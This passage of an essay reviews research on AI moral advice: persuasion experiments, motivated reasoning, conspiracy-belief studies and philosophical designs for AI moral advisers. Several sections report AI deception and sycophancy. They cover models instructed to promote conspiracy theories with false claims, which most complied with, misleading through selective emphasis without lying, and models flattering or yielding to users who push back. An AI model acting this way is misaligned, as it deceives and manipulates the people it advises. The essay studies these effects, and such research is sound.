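Several experiments have used AIs to argue directly for a moral conclusion. In an early one, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) showed people ChatGPT's advice on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both answers on different occasions. People's judgements tended to follow whichever advice they read, and most said they would have judged the same way without it.

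Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether such effects last. They built two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued for whatever produces the most well-being overall. First, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two versions, assigned at random, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them once more on their own.

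Each AI strengthened the kind of moral thinking it argued for and left the other kind roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and by 0.98 in their attachment to good outcomes. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73, perhaps partly because people remembered their conclusions about those particular dilemmas. In a second experiment, however, the changes carried over to people's views on social and political policies.

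This study comes closer to challenging people's values than most research on AI advice, because people disagree about whether rules or outcomes matter more even when they agree on the facts. It shows that people will reconsider such questions with an AI when someone assigns them one. But the two AIs moved similar people towards rival moral theories, so being persuaded by an AI is not evidence that someone's values have improved.

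Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found lasting effects from shorter conversations. They had 53 young people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency on acts a person had rated above five and for strictness on acts rated below five. Among the people who returned two weeks later, average ratings had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8 where the chatbot had argued for leniency and risen from 3.2 to 4.7 where it had argued for strictness.

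The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation. Still, the experiment by Lyu and colleagues is stronger evidence because it randomly assigned the direction in which the AI pushed. Teng and colleagues also found that people liked the persuading chatbot about as much as one that made neutral conversation, and found the two equally convincing. It seems that an AI can challenge people's moral views without annoying them, but they may not notice when it does.

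However, people don't accept moral advice blindly. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues, which *Tailored to you* cites, people were reluctant to adopt badly justified advice. This reluctance offers some protection against a clumsy adviser, but less against a skilful one.

### Acting on the advice

Few of these experiments checked what people did afterwards. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,302 people in the UK two to three weeks after a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most had discussed their health, career or relationships, and 75.6% of this group said they had followed the AI's advice. In a comparison group that had only chatted about hobbies, 59.5% said the same. The difference of 16 percentage points is a better measure of how much more people act when they go to an AI with a personal problem.

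People were about as likely to report following advice with large consequences as advice with small ones. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed it. When the AI had personal details about the user, the overall share who said they had followed its advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. Weeks later, though, people who had received advice had no higher well-being than those who had talked about their hobbies.

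Ringing the lawyer, the last step in the widow's case, may therefore not be the hardest. But people in this study chose the subject, and advice on their health or career mostly helps them get what they already want. Someone who takes an AI's suggestion to exercise more might still ignore its suggestion to give away half her savings. The results are also self-reported, and the high rate among those who discussed hobbies suggests that people overstated what they did.

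### Why some studies find harm and others find moderation

Cheng and colleagues found that agreement made people surer they were right, but Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot drew people with opposite leanings closer together. In their three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues detected no effect of a confirming adviser on people's intellectual humility. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) contrasts Cheng and colleagues' results with the *Financial Times* data editor's argument that AIs tend to steer users towards mainstream and expert opinion.

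The studies conflict partly because they used different comparisons. In the gun-control experiment, the validating chatbot made views 2.68 points more extreme than a conversation about pets did, and the questioning chatbot made them 2.28 points less extreme. The two chatbots therefore differed by 4.96 points, nearly twice the effect of validation alone. Cheng and colleagues could compare approval only with disapproval. If their effects divided in the same way, which nobody has tested, approval would account for just over half of the gaps they found. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbots with no conversation at all, so criticism couldn't inflate their results.

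The tasks also differed. People describing an old quarrel want to think well of themselves, and the other person isn't there to object. They have less to defend when deciding how to invest a few dollars, and even a friendly chatbot may mention something they have overlooked. In the number game, ordinary GPT-5.1 had little opportunity to point out what people had missed, because they learned only from the sequences it picked. The same tendency to agree could therefore make an assistant useful in one setting and misleading in another.

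The results also depend on how strongly researchers instructed the AI to side with users. Ordinary models did not make people's views more extreme in the studies by Conlon and Schwardmann or by Rathje and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues instructed their model to treat the user's actions as justified, though they report that it endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. But two AIs can endorse users equally often and still give different advice. The warning-label study used the same kind of model and also instructed it not to suggest any action unless the user asked about one. An ordinary assistant can suggest, without being asked, that the user talk to the other person.

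Everyday AI advice is therefore probably less harmful than advice from a model instructed to flatter, but it isn't necessarily a good source of challenges to people's values. If the *Financial Times* editor is right, ordinary AIs mostly challenge people whose opinions are unusual. An AI might give a widow who planned to leave everything to famine relief thoughtful reasons to provide for her children, but might not mention strangers to a widow who had never considered leaving them anything.

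## Whether better reasoning corrects values or defends them

Many of these experiments used GPT-4o, and current systems reason far better. Suppose the widow asks an AI that argues better than any human to help her defend equal halves. It might see what is wrong with her plan and find no honest defence of it, or it might write a defence that neither she nor her daughter could answer. Which outcome is more likely depends on what stops people from believing whatever suits them, and on whether a better reasoner would remove that obstacle.

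### The need for a justification

Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people can't believe things just because they want to. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. But their search for support is biased. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university remembers her good marks more readily than her bad ones, and may come up with a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that she would have remembered different things if she had wanted a different answer.

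On this account, people stop deceiving themselves when they run out of excuses. The widow may be unable to think of a good reason why six years of lost pay shouldn't count. An AI can give her ten in a few seconds, such as that her daughter chose to help, that her son would have helped if he had lived nearer, or that nobody should expect payment for helping someone they love. She only has to pick the one she likes. An AI that keeps supplying excuses therefore loosens the limit that Kunda describes.

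An AI doesn't remove the limit, though. It can supply excuses that a person lacked the time or skill to find, but an honest AI can't supply ones that the facts contradict. If the payslips show that the daughter gave up $150,000, it can't help her mother believe that the daughter gave up nothing. Kunda also notes that people seem to accept unwelcome conclusions when they meet strong arguments for them, and an AI can supply strong arguments too.

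Kunda separates the wish to reach an accurate conclusion from the wish to reach a particular one. Wanting the good de dicto, meaning wanting whatever turns out to be good, is a moral version of the wish to be accurate. The wish to be accurate often makes people think harder, but it improves their conclusions only if they know a better way of reasoning and can use it. A capable AI could show them one, so it should help people who want to get a moral question right, but it may not help people who want a particular answer.

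Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argues that reasons play an even smaller part in moral judgement. People usually judge by intuition, he says, and construct their reasons afterwards, like a lawyer defending a client. His best-known example is a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, tell nobody and feel closer as a result. Most people say this was wrong. They mention dangers that the story rules out, and when they run out of reasons they still say it was wrong.

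If most moral judgement is like this, people don't need much justification, and an AI that writes better justifications will barely change what its users believe. It may have more effect on what other people tolerate. A poor excuse might be enough to make the widow comfortable with equal halves, but she might need a good argument to satisfy her daughter.

In Haidt's model, people seldom argue themselves out of their first intuitions, but other people can persuade them to see a case differently, and an AI might do the same. Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, goes further and argues that reasoning can interrupt an automatic judgement, and that intuitions may themselves come from earlier reasoning. Someone who gave up meat after months of thought may later recoil from bacon without thinking. So an argument that doesn't persuade someone now might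 still shape how they react next year.

### Whether clever people are better at fooling themselves

If people mainly use their reasoning to defend what they already believe, the best reasoners should be the most biased. Dan Kahan and colleagues seemed to find exactly that in a study of what they called *motivated numeracy*. They showed some of their 1,111 American participants invented figures on cities that had, or hadn't, banned people from carrying concealed handguns:

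| | Crime fell | Crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

The figures count against the ban, because crime fell in 75% of the cities that had one and in 84% of the cities without one. At a glance the ban seems to work, because the 75% amounts to 223 cities. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which made the figures favour the ban. Others saw the numbers presented as results from a skin cream trial.

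In total, 59% of people got the puzzle wrong. Highly numerate people did better on the skin cream version. On the gun version, they did clearly better than others only when the right answer suited their politics. Among highly numerate people, those who would welcome the right answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those who would not. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues proposed that everyone accepts the quick answer when they like it, and that only numerate people can work out a better one when they don't.

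The result became famous, but attempts to replicate it have often failed. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counts one successful replication by an independent team, six failures and three mixed results. Some of these classifications are open to argument. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) is listed as a failure, but it reports that the effect did appear among 746 Western Europeans, and that highly numerate people were no more polarised than others.

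Kahan had objected that the failed replications relied on small samples that didn't represent the American public. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested 2,355 people from a panel that one of the original researchers agreed was representative enough, and covered four topics besides gun control. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics. This bias was about the same size in numerate people as in everyone else, but numerate people did better whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the less numerate half showed a larger bias than the more numerate half, 19 points compared with 2, though that difference could be chance.

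Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Mind over bias*, in which 504 people in the UK rated nearly 5,000 news messages between them. On political topics, people who were more inclined to reflect were probably slightly less biased than others.

McKenna and Dunning (2024), in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, suggest why ability makes so little difference to bias. In three studies with 2,799 people, participants again got the right answer more often when they liked it, but they reached it through bad reasoning that happened to give the right result, rather than by working out the table. If a justification only has to be convenient, being able to find a valid one helps little, so an AI that is brilliant at defending people's views may add little to what they can already do themselves.

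I would not lean on this too heavily, since in all these studies the person who wanted the answer also did the reasoning.

People find it hard to forget an unwelcome answer once they have worked it out. An AI's ability does not depend on what its user wants, so it can read the table perfectly and then mention only the part the user will like, if its training or instructions favour agreement. Also, unlike the puzzle, the widow's question may have no right answer.

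### Philosophers' judgements and philosophers' dinners

Professional philosophers are a closer test for values because they train for years in moral reasoning. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and two comparison groups several moral cases in different orders. In a typical pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people. You can save them in one case by pushing a man into its path, and in the other by switching it to a track where it will kill one person. Someone who has just condemned the push may judge the switch more harshly than someone who reads about the switch first.

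The order of the cases affected all three groups about equally. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Adjusting principles to fit cases is a respectable method in ethics, but some philosophers had apparently found a principle to support a verdict they might not have reached had the cases come in a different order, which looks a lot like rationalization.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to reflect on other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. Order and framing effects were no smaller among these participants. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgements.

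These results count against the idea that skill at moral reasoning corrects moral judgement, but they don't show that it makes judgement worse, since philosophers did no worse than other academics. An AI could reduce order effects quite mechanically by considering the same cases in every order and flagging the verdicts that change. The widow could welcome that check without wanting new values.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors to test whether ethicists behave better than their colleagues. In the results, published in 2014, 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other subjects. Yet 37% of ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of professors in other subjects. Ethicists and professors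 outside philosophy thus differed by 41 percentage points in their opinions but only 8 points in what they reported eating. The ethicists also behaved no better overall in other areas the survey covered, such as voting and answering students' emails.

Perhaps people who already worry about eating meat are more likely to become ethicists, in which case their reasoning may not have changed even their opinions. If it did, they mostly did not act on their new opinions.

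### Arguments from other people

Philosophers who reflect alone may be using reason in the way it works worst. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that reasoning evolved to help people justify themselves to others, persuade them, and judge their arguments. People are biased and lazy when they produce arguments, because they want to win and can wait to see which objections come up. They are much more demanding when they judge someone else's arguments, because they don't want to be misled.

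In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues had people solve reasoning problems and explain their answers. Participants then judged explanations that supposedly came from other people, one of which was secretly their own. More than half of those who didn't recognise their own explanation rejected it, and they were more likely to do so when their answer had been wrong.

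Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found something similar with tables like Kahan's. They had 76 students interpret data on politically charged and neutral topics. Half the students first chose between rival explanations of the data, one of which was correct. Among the more numerate students, this raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 68% and shrank the gap between welcome and unwelcome answers from 25 percentage points to 3. These students showed little bias when they could compare interpretations instead of having to find one themselves.

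The less numerate students also became less biased, but their share of correct answers fell from 28% to 13%. They apparently couldn't tell which explanation was right. The study was small and nearly all the students were liberals, so the exact figures don't mean much. Still, seeing a good argument next to bad ones may help only people who can follow it. As AIs get better at reasoning, more of their users could, like the less numerate students, be unable to tell which argument is right.

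If Mercier and Sperber are right, an AI adviser has an advantage over private reflection because users will check arguments that come from someone else. But people check most carefully when they disagree, so an AI that argues for what the widow already thinks may get as little scrutiny as she gives her own reasoning.

There is good evidence that arguments from others can change behaviour. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, could watch a video, and discussed the topic in groups for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

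The researchers also obtained campus dining receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of purchases of at least $4.99 in both groups contained meat. Afterward, the figure was 45% in the meat group and still 52% in the charity group. The meat group's share thus fell by about a seventh after less than an hour of discussion. The receipts don't depend on the students' own reports, so they are stronger evidence about the last step than the surveys of people who say they followed an AI's advice.

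The students hadn't asked anyone to question their diet, but they still responded when the topic came up on the syllabus. However, the researchers couldn't tell whether the article, the video or the discussion made the difference, and footage of a factory farm may work by upsetting people. Most students presumably disliked cruelty to animals already, so the class may have challenged how they acted on their values more than the values themselves. The study also had no group that studied a defence of eating meat. If such a class had led students to eat more meat, we would conclude that students follow whatever argument they hear last.

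### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later.

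The result suggests that many conspiracy theorists had never heard a good answer to their particular evidence. Many people had assumed instead that conspiracy theorists hold their beliefs to meet some psychological need and so can't be argued out of them. If people respond this well to an argument they didn't ask for, a capable AI might correct even reluctant users.

But the AI in the experiment argued only for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had it argue for either side. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then told an AI to argue for or against the theory, and in most versions allowed the AI to lie. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

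| AI | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the AIs were free to lie, they promoted these theories about as well as they refuted them. One participant's confidence that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation with ordinary GPT-4o. In the GPT-4o experiments, people also thought the AI that promoted a theory was more collaborative, made stronger arguments and was no more biased than the one that refuted it.

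The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. When a second conversation corrected the AI's false claims, belief fell below where it had started. The participant who worried about chemtrails ended up at 10%. But the researchers had told these people that the AI had misled them, and nobody would tell them that in ordinary life.

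He and colleagues found a similar mixture in their fact-checking experiment. When a chatbot said a false headline was true, people's trust in it rose by 0.45 points out of five, about half as much as when a chatbot said a true headline was true. People evidently have some resistance to falsehood, but they showed none when a chatbot said a true headline was false.

The instruction to use only accurate claims made the biggest difference. It cut GPT-4o's success at promoting the theories by about two-thirds but barely affected its success at refuting them. In roughly 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't. In many of these, it set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Kunda's limit applied to the model too, because it had to justify the conclusion honestly and sometimes couldn't.

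Even when its claims were accurate, GPT-4o made people somewhat more inclined to believe conspiracy theories by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. An AI can therefore mislead without lying, as the Bayesian account of selected evidence predicts.

### What greater ability would add

If people are easier to persuade of the truth than of an error, a more capable adviser should help someone with a mistaken view, even if that person would rather hear that they are right. An adviser trying to confirm the view would have far fewer good arguments to offer than one challenging it. If people are equally easy to persuade of either, a more capable adviser would only make a stronger case for whichever side the user asked for.

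A simple formula shows how much depends on this. Let *c* be the share of mistaken people who choose an adviser that supports them, *t* the distance an adviser moves people when it argues for the truth, and *f* the distance when it argues for the mistake. Then

average movement towards the truth = (1 − *c*) × *t* − *c* × *f*

In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, about 70% of the people who chose either agreement or challenge chose agreement, so let *c* be 0.7. With ordinary GPT-4o's results, the average is 0.3 × 12.9 − 0.7 × 11.9, or about −4.5 points, which means that people end up further from the truth on average.

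The newer models do worse. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 moved people by an average of 20.1 points when arguing for a theory and 20.3 when arguing against it. They were much more persuasive than GPT-4o in both directions, though the experiments had different participants and a slightly different design. The average movement is about −8 points with their results, compared with about +0.1 with the version of GPT-4o that had to be accurate.

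Making an AI more persuasive by the same factor in both directions increases its net effect but doesn't change whether that effect favors the truth or the mistake. The effect favors the truth only if *t* / *f* is greater than *c* / (1 − *c*), where *t* and *f* are the effectiveness of arguments for the truth and for the mistake, and *c* is the share of people who choose support. If 70% choose support, arguments for the truth must be at least 2.3 times as effective as arguments for the mistake. If half choose a challenge, any advantage for the truth is enough.

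These numbers only illustrate the argument. The participants were unsure of their theories, while people are often sure of their values. The AIs argued as persuasively as they could, whereas an ordinary assistant that takes the user's side still mentions some points against it. The formula also leaves out people who were already right, and they lose nothing by having an adviser that agrees with them.

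Greater ability might also change the ratio. A better reasoner is more likely to notice that a conclusion doesn't follow and, if honest, will tell the user. GPT-5.2 behaved this way in the last of the four experiments. When Costello and colleagues told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory 62.5% of the time and refused another 15.6%, and belief fell by 14 points. But Claude, Gemini and Grok were also advanced models, and they complied in 88% to 97% of cases. The difference seems to come more from how companies train their models than from how capable the models are.

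Users' ability to judge arguments may also limit the ratio, because people can favour the better argument only if they can tell which one it is. An AI that understands more than its users can tell them both truths and errors that they can't check. Frequent users of AI were harder to persuade in either direction in the conspiracy experiments, so people may learn some caution, but it would make them resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

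### Why values may be different

A fact-checker can test the claims in a conspiracy theory, but not a value such as "My children come before strangers". An instruction to be accurate would therefore hardly restrict an AI that defended or attacked that value. Lyu and colleagues' two AIs moved people towards rival moral theories, and neither needed to lie. For basic values, then, the usual case may be closer to the top rows of the table than to the bottom one.

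If there are no moral facts, arguments can't favour the moral truth, but they might still favour values that are easier to hold consistently or to defend to people who start from different ones. If there are moral facts, arguments for them should have an advantage among people who reason well enough. But the correct view could be strange, and people find familiar conclusions easier to accept. If humans are bad at philosophy, as Bostrom suggests, it is hard to guess how they would respond to arguments that no human has produced.

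On the other hand, people defend many bad values with false claims. Supporters of slavery in the American South claimed that enslaved people were contented and couldn't look after themselves. An adviser that refused to say anything false would have deprived them of much of their case, even if it never said that owning people was wrong. It couldn't have refuted a slaveholder who admitted that he simply valued his own comfort more than their freedom, but few people like to admit that, even to themselves.

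So accuracy could correct values indirectly, wherever people need a false belief to feel justified. Haidt's story about the brother and sister casts doubt on this, since people kept their verdict after losing every fact that supported it, but the meat class gives some hope. Both probably happen, and no experiment has measured which is more common for the values that matter most.

### Other people's advisers

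The widow's daughter can also ask an AI whether equal halves is fair, and it will tell her about the lost pay and pension. She can then answer the widow's defence, however good it is, with an equally capable reply. Mercier and Sperber would expect this to work better than a private conversation, because each side judges the other's arguments strictly. Psychologists have long known that most people fail certain logic puzzles alone, but small groups who talk them over usually succeed.

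In research that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others reasoned more carefully, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. A widow who expects her children to question the will may therefore ask her AI for objections at the start. If she learns this only after she has decided, she may just ask it for a better defence.

Public debate could give the truth an advantage it lacks in private. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a hypothetical social media post about their theory before and after talking to the AI. When the AI had argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude or Grok had argued for the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by only about 9 points, which could be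 chance. People had changed their beliefs by similar amounts in both directions, but they were much more cautious about repeating a theory than about rejecting one.

This is probably because people don't want to look foolish. That motive helps them reject conspiracy theories, because the claims they would be embarrassed to make are usually false. With values, it protects whatever most people already think. In the South in 1850, it would have kept many doubts about slavery private.

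Debate also depends on who takes part. The widow's daughter has an interest in raising the lost pay, and the widow's son has an interest in answering. Neither has any reason to ask an AI whether the money should go to strangers, and the strangers don't know there is a will.

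## How advisers and institutions could make challenge more acceptable

The widow will probably consider strangers only if her adviser mentions them. Philosophers were designing AI moral advisers before ChatGPT existed, and advisers built on two of their designs would treat her quite differently.

### Applying the user's principles

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) begins with people's failure to live up to their own moral standards. For example, a shopper who cares about hens can't tell which eggs are free range. The paper proposes software that would ask people for their moral criteria, gather the relevant facts and recommend the option that best fits those criteria. For people who can't state a principle, it would ask about particular cases and work out rules from their answers.

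This artificial adviser is modelled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's *ideal observer*, an imagined judge who knows every non-moral fact, has no stake in the outcome, feels no distorting emotion and is always consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, who gives everyone the same verdict, the adviser bases its verdicts on the user's principles, so a Catholic and a utilitarian could get different answers to the same question.

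Suppose the widow tells the adviser that she wants to be fair to both children, and that anyone who gives something up for the family should get it back. The adviser finds that her daughter lost $150,000 in pay and about $90,000 in pension. Repaying that $240,000 and splitting the remaining $360,000 equally would give the daughter $420,000 and the son $180,000. The adviser would be challenging the widow's plan without questioning her aim. It wouldn't mention strangers, because they aren't in her criteria.

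Giubilini and Savulescu think the adviser could still lead people to question their principles. If the widow had said that everyone's welfare matters equally, it would tell her to leave nearly everything to people in extreme poverty. She would have to change her will or admit that she doesn't hold that principle. Philosophers call this process of adjusting principles and judgements to fit each other *reflective equilibrium*. In their example, a utilitarian who hears that he should give most of his income away may settle for giving a third, or give up utilitarianism. That may be sensible, since a principle with absurd results is often a bad one, but it also lets people drop whichever principle they would find hardest to follow.

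The two philosophers also object that their own design would serve a psychopath as well as a saint. It would make people more moral only if they already had some commitment to being moral, and many don't. The philosophers would therefore add "moral filters", chosen with the help of experts, so that the adviser refused to help with killing or stealing. These filters could prevent some harm, but they wouldn't stop the adviser from helping someone write an unfair will, and they give nobody a reason to improve. Later versions might suggest other values and even try to persuade users to adopt them, but the adviser would then be doing more than applying the user's own principles.

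### Questioning the user's principles

Lara and Deckers (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that the user of this design may never understand how the result follows from her values, because she only has to accept or reject it. If the machine broke, she would be little better at making moral decisions than before. They also object that the system doesn't encourage her to question the values she has entered. She may even become more attached to them because a reliable machine has been using them.

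In their alternative, the user proposes an answer and the assistant checks it for false premises, vague words, bad logic and conflicts with common moral views, without starting from a list of values. It also warns her if she is too tired or hungry to think well. It might ask "Is this your last reason?" or whether she realises that two of her claims contradict each other. She always makes the final decision.

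When the widow says that equal halves would be fair, this assistant asks whether she means the same sum for each child or the same once she counts what each gave up. It also asks whether she knows what six years of shorter hours cost her daughter. She might arrive at the same $420,000 and $180,000, but she could now explain the figures to her son. If the assistant keeps asking why, it will eventually reach her belief that her children come first. She may answer that they are hers and she needs no further reason. The assistant can suggest opposing considerations, but if her facts are right and her views are consistent, it has no further fault to point out.

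The Socratic assistant can therefore challenge values as well as means without requiring users to defer to its moral judgment. Lara (2021) defends it in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, arguing that it strengthens people's capacity to decide for themselves. Building one was a research project in 2019, but today anyone can get most of what it offers by pasting the list of questions into a chatbot.

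It is harder to make such an assistant neutral. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that keep it from favouring any moral theory, but it can ask only a few of the many possible questions, and choosing them requires some view of what matters. One question on their list is whether the user knows that her value is uncommon. The assistant would ask this of a widow who is leaving everything to famine relief, but not of one who is leaving everything to her children. Unusual moral views are often mistaken, so the question has some use. But in a society where most people share a moral error, it would mostly trouble those who don't.

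Lara and Deckers admit that their assistant can't directly correct a weak will or strong emotions. They hope that good arguments will motivate people, perhaps with help from virtual reality that shows them how their choices affect others far away. They say less about why anyone would choose an assistant that keeps questioning them. They suggest giving it a personality like the user's, which might win her trust, but such an assistant could easily end up copying her opinions too.

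### Choosing the adviser in advance

People might accept more challenge if they chose their adviser's style before they had a decision to defend. For example, a widow could tell her AI to question every large decision she makes, months before she writes her will. She wouldn't yet know which of her plans it would criticise.

Evidence from other choices suggests that people would be more willing to accept challenge if they chose it in advance. Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people pick films to watch that evening or on later days. They mostly picked light films for the same evening and more serious ones for later. Similarly, Rogers and Bazerman (2008) found that people were more willing to back policies they thought they should support but didn't much want, such as a higher petrol price, if the policies would start in the distant future.

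Choosing a challenging adviser in advance does little good if people can reverse the choice as soon as the criticism hurts. A company could impose a delay, so that a request for a gentler adviser took effect only after a day or two. Some people do want to bind themselves like this. When Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or goal they had set, 28% took it, although it paid no extra interest. But savers already know what they want and fear that they will weaken, whereas someone who asks an AI to question her values doesn't know where she will end up, which may make her less willing to commit. Because these experiments are about films, petrol and savings, they suggest that advance choice is worth testing with AI advisers but don't show that it works.

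### Making challenge the default

Most people never change many of the settings on their phones, so a company could make challenge the default and let people turn it off. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants, and found an average effect of *d* = 0.68. The conversion used earlier for selective exposure turns that into odds:

odds with the default = odds without it × e^(1.81 × 0.68) ≈ odds without it × 3.4

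When Ibrahim and colleagues offered people three advisers, about 20% to 25% chose the one that challenged them. If defaults had their average effect here, making that adviser the default would raise its share to between 46% and 53%.

That is probably too optimistic. Someone who has joined a pension scheme by default can forget about it for years, but each objection from a challenging adviser reminds the user that they could switch. The effect of defaults also varied widely between the 58 studies, and it was larger when people took the default as a recommendation. But people who had to use a challenging adviser for three weeks were not clearly more likely to quit than those with an agreeable one. Defaults also suit the many people who overlook moral information through inattention rather than evasion, though they do the least for people who would have chosen another adviser.

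A model that challenges users by default must also keep doing so when they object, because one that gives way at the first complaint does not really challenge them. Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back.

### Acknowledging the user's view first

An adviser can make its criticism easier to accept by showing that it has understood the view it criticises. Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) studied this as *conversational receptiveness*. They had people rate messages by how willing the writer seemed to engage with opposing views, then trained an algorithm to find the wording that predicted the ratings. Receptive writers hedge their claims, mention points of agreement, acknowledge the other person's view, and say what they favour more often than what they reject.

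Government executives who argued about contentious policies in this receptive style were rated by their partners as better teammates and advisers. The executives' own ratings of how receptive they had been did not predict these judgments. On Wikipedia, editors who began a dispute receptively were less likely to be personally attacked later. The researchers then taught the style to some writers through short instructions. People who disagreed with these writers were more willing to work with them and rated their messages as more persuasive.

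A language model can follow such a recipe every time without getting annoyed. It could tell the widow that she is right to want both children to feel equally loved, but that equal sums might not achieve this because her daughter already made sacrifices during those six years. The blunt, accuracy-first chatbot in the policy experiment may have lacked this kind of acknowledgement. People can like warmth without needing agreement. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers with social impact, MacAskill says he read many of the complaints about the loss of GPT-4o and concluded that users mainly missed an AI that behaved like a friend.

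There is better evidence that considerate phrasing can keep people talking than that it can change their minds. In an experiment by Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), 1,574 people discussed gun control online with someone who disagreed, and an AI suggested more understanding ways to phrase some of the messages. The suggestions improved the conversations but did not change people's views on gun policy. An adviser can also be so considerate that people miss its objection. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took even neutral replies as approval, so a hedged criticism after two sentences of appreciation may sound like a yes. The adviser would do better to state its objection clearly and express any doubt about whether it is right.

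### Letting people find out that it isn't so bad

Some reluctance to hear opposing views comes from expecting the experience to be more unpleasant than it is, as Dorison and colleagues showed with political speeches. Wald, Kardas and Epley (2024) found the same error about conversation. In three experiments with 1,264 American adults, people underestimated how much they would enjoy talking to someone who disagreed with them, partly because they expected to find less common ground than they did.

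A company could use this by giving every new user a few challenging conversations and then asking which style they want. But some of the pleasure of talking to a stranger comes from making a connection, and a chatbot may offer less of that. Ibrahim and colleagues let people try a challenging adviser for only three turns before choosing, and most still picked the agreeable one. A trial will reassure only those people who wrongly expect to dislike being challenged.

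### Disagreement in groups

People in a group encounter each other's views without having to choose an adviser that challenges them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), mostly at Google DeepMind, built an AI mediator for groups, named the *Habermas Machine* after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They tested it in Britain on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

Each member of a small group privately writes down an opinion. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's common ground, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and shows the group the winning statement. Members criticise it, the first model writes new versions in response, and the group chooses again.

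The experiments had 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and outside judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and fairer. Agreement among members rose by about eight percentage points, but it did not rise when people only read each other's opinions without a mediator. The revised statements gave real weight to the minority's criticisms, although members' views tended to move towards the majority's.

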